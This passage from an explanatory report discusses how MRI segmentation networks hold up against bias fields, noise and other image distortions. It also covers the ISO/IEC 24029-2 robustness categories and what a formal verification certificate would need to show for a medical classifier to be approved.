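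| Contrast compression | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Random motion | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Ghosting (repeated outlines) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Bias field | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In Boone and colleagues' tests, bias fields did far less harm on average than noise, smoothing or contrast expansion. This is some reason to doubt that verification in MRI should target them first, though the comparison depends on severities the researchers chose by eye, and normalising each scan would have removed the uniform part of the field. But for ventricles, the bias field increased the standard deviation of the scores by 0.11, more than noise did, so it affected some scans much more than others. A certificate for each image would help by identifying the scans on which shading can't change the result.

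Noise degraded performance the most. It is also the hardest of these changes to certify against, because it has a separate value at every point of the scan. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam cite the benchmark as a reason to extend their verification work beyond brightness.

Training on all eleven changes reduced the average loss from 0.12 to 0.03 for hippocampi and from 0.18 to 0.08 for lesions. In a separate experiment with noise, the networks became robust only up to the strongest noise used in training. Augmentation therefore depends on realistic ranges as much as certification does. The benchmark scores outlines rather than diagnoses, so the figures don't apply directly to classifiers.

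### Standards and formal evidence

According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), the 2022 draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 divides robustness verification into stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same over a set fits best under stability. A hospital can use these categories to help name the property, but not to decide which bias fields or ranges the set should include.

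The survey describes verification as suitable only for small networks and favours testing and statistical methods. This is too pessimistic about network size for bias fields. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* analyses networks with millions of ReLUs, although such an analysis may not produce a certificate.

The Airbus study is more optimistic, presenting formal verification as a way to meet aviation's thorough certification requirements by proving that certain mispredictions can't occur. Here "certification" means approval of an aircraft system, which takes much more than a mathematical certificate for a set of images. For a medical classifier, a convincing case would need field measurements from the scanners in use, expert readings of the most heavily altered images, a verified copy of the preprocessing software, and test scans from the hospitals that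 will use the classifier.
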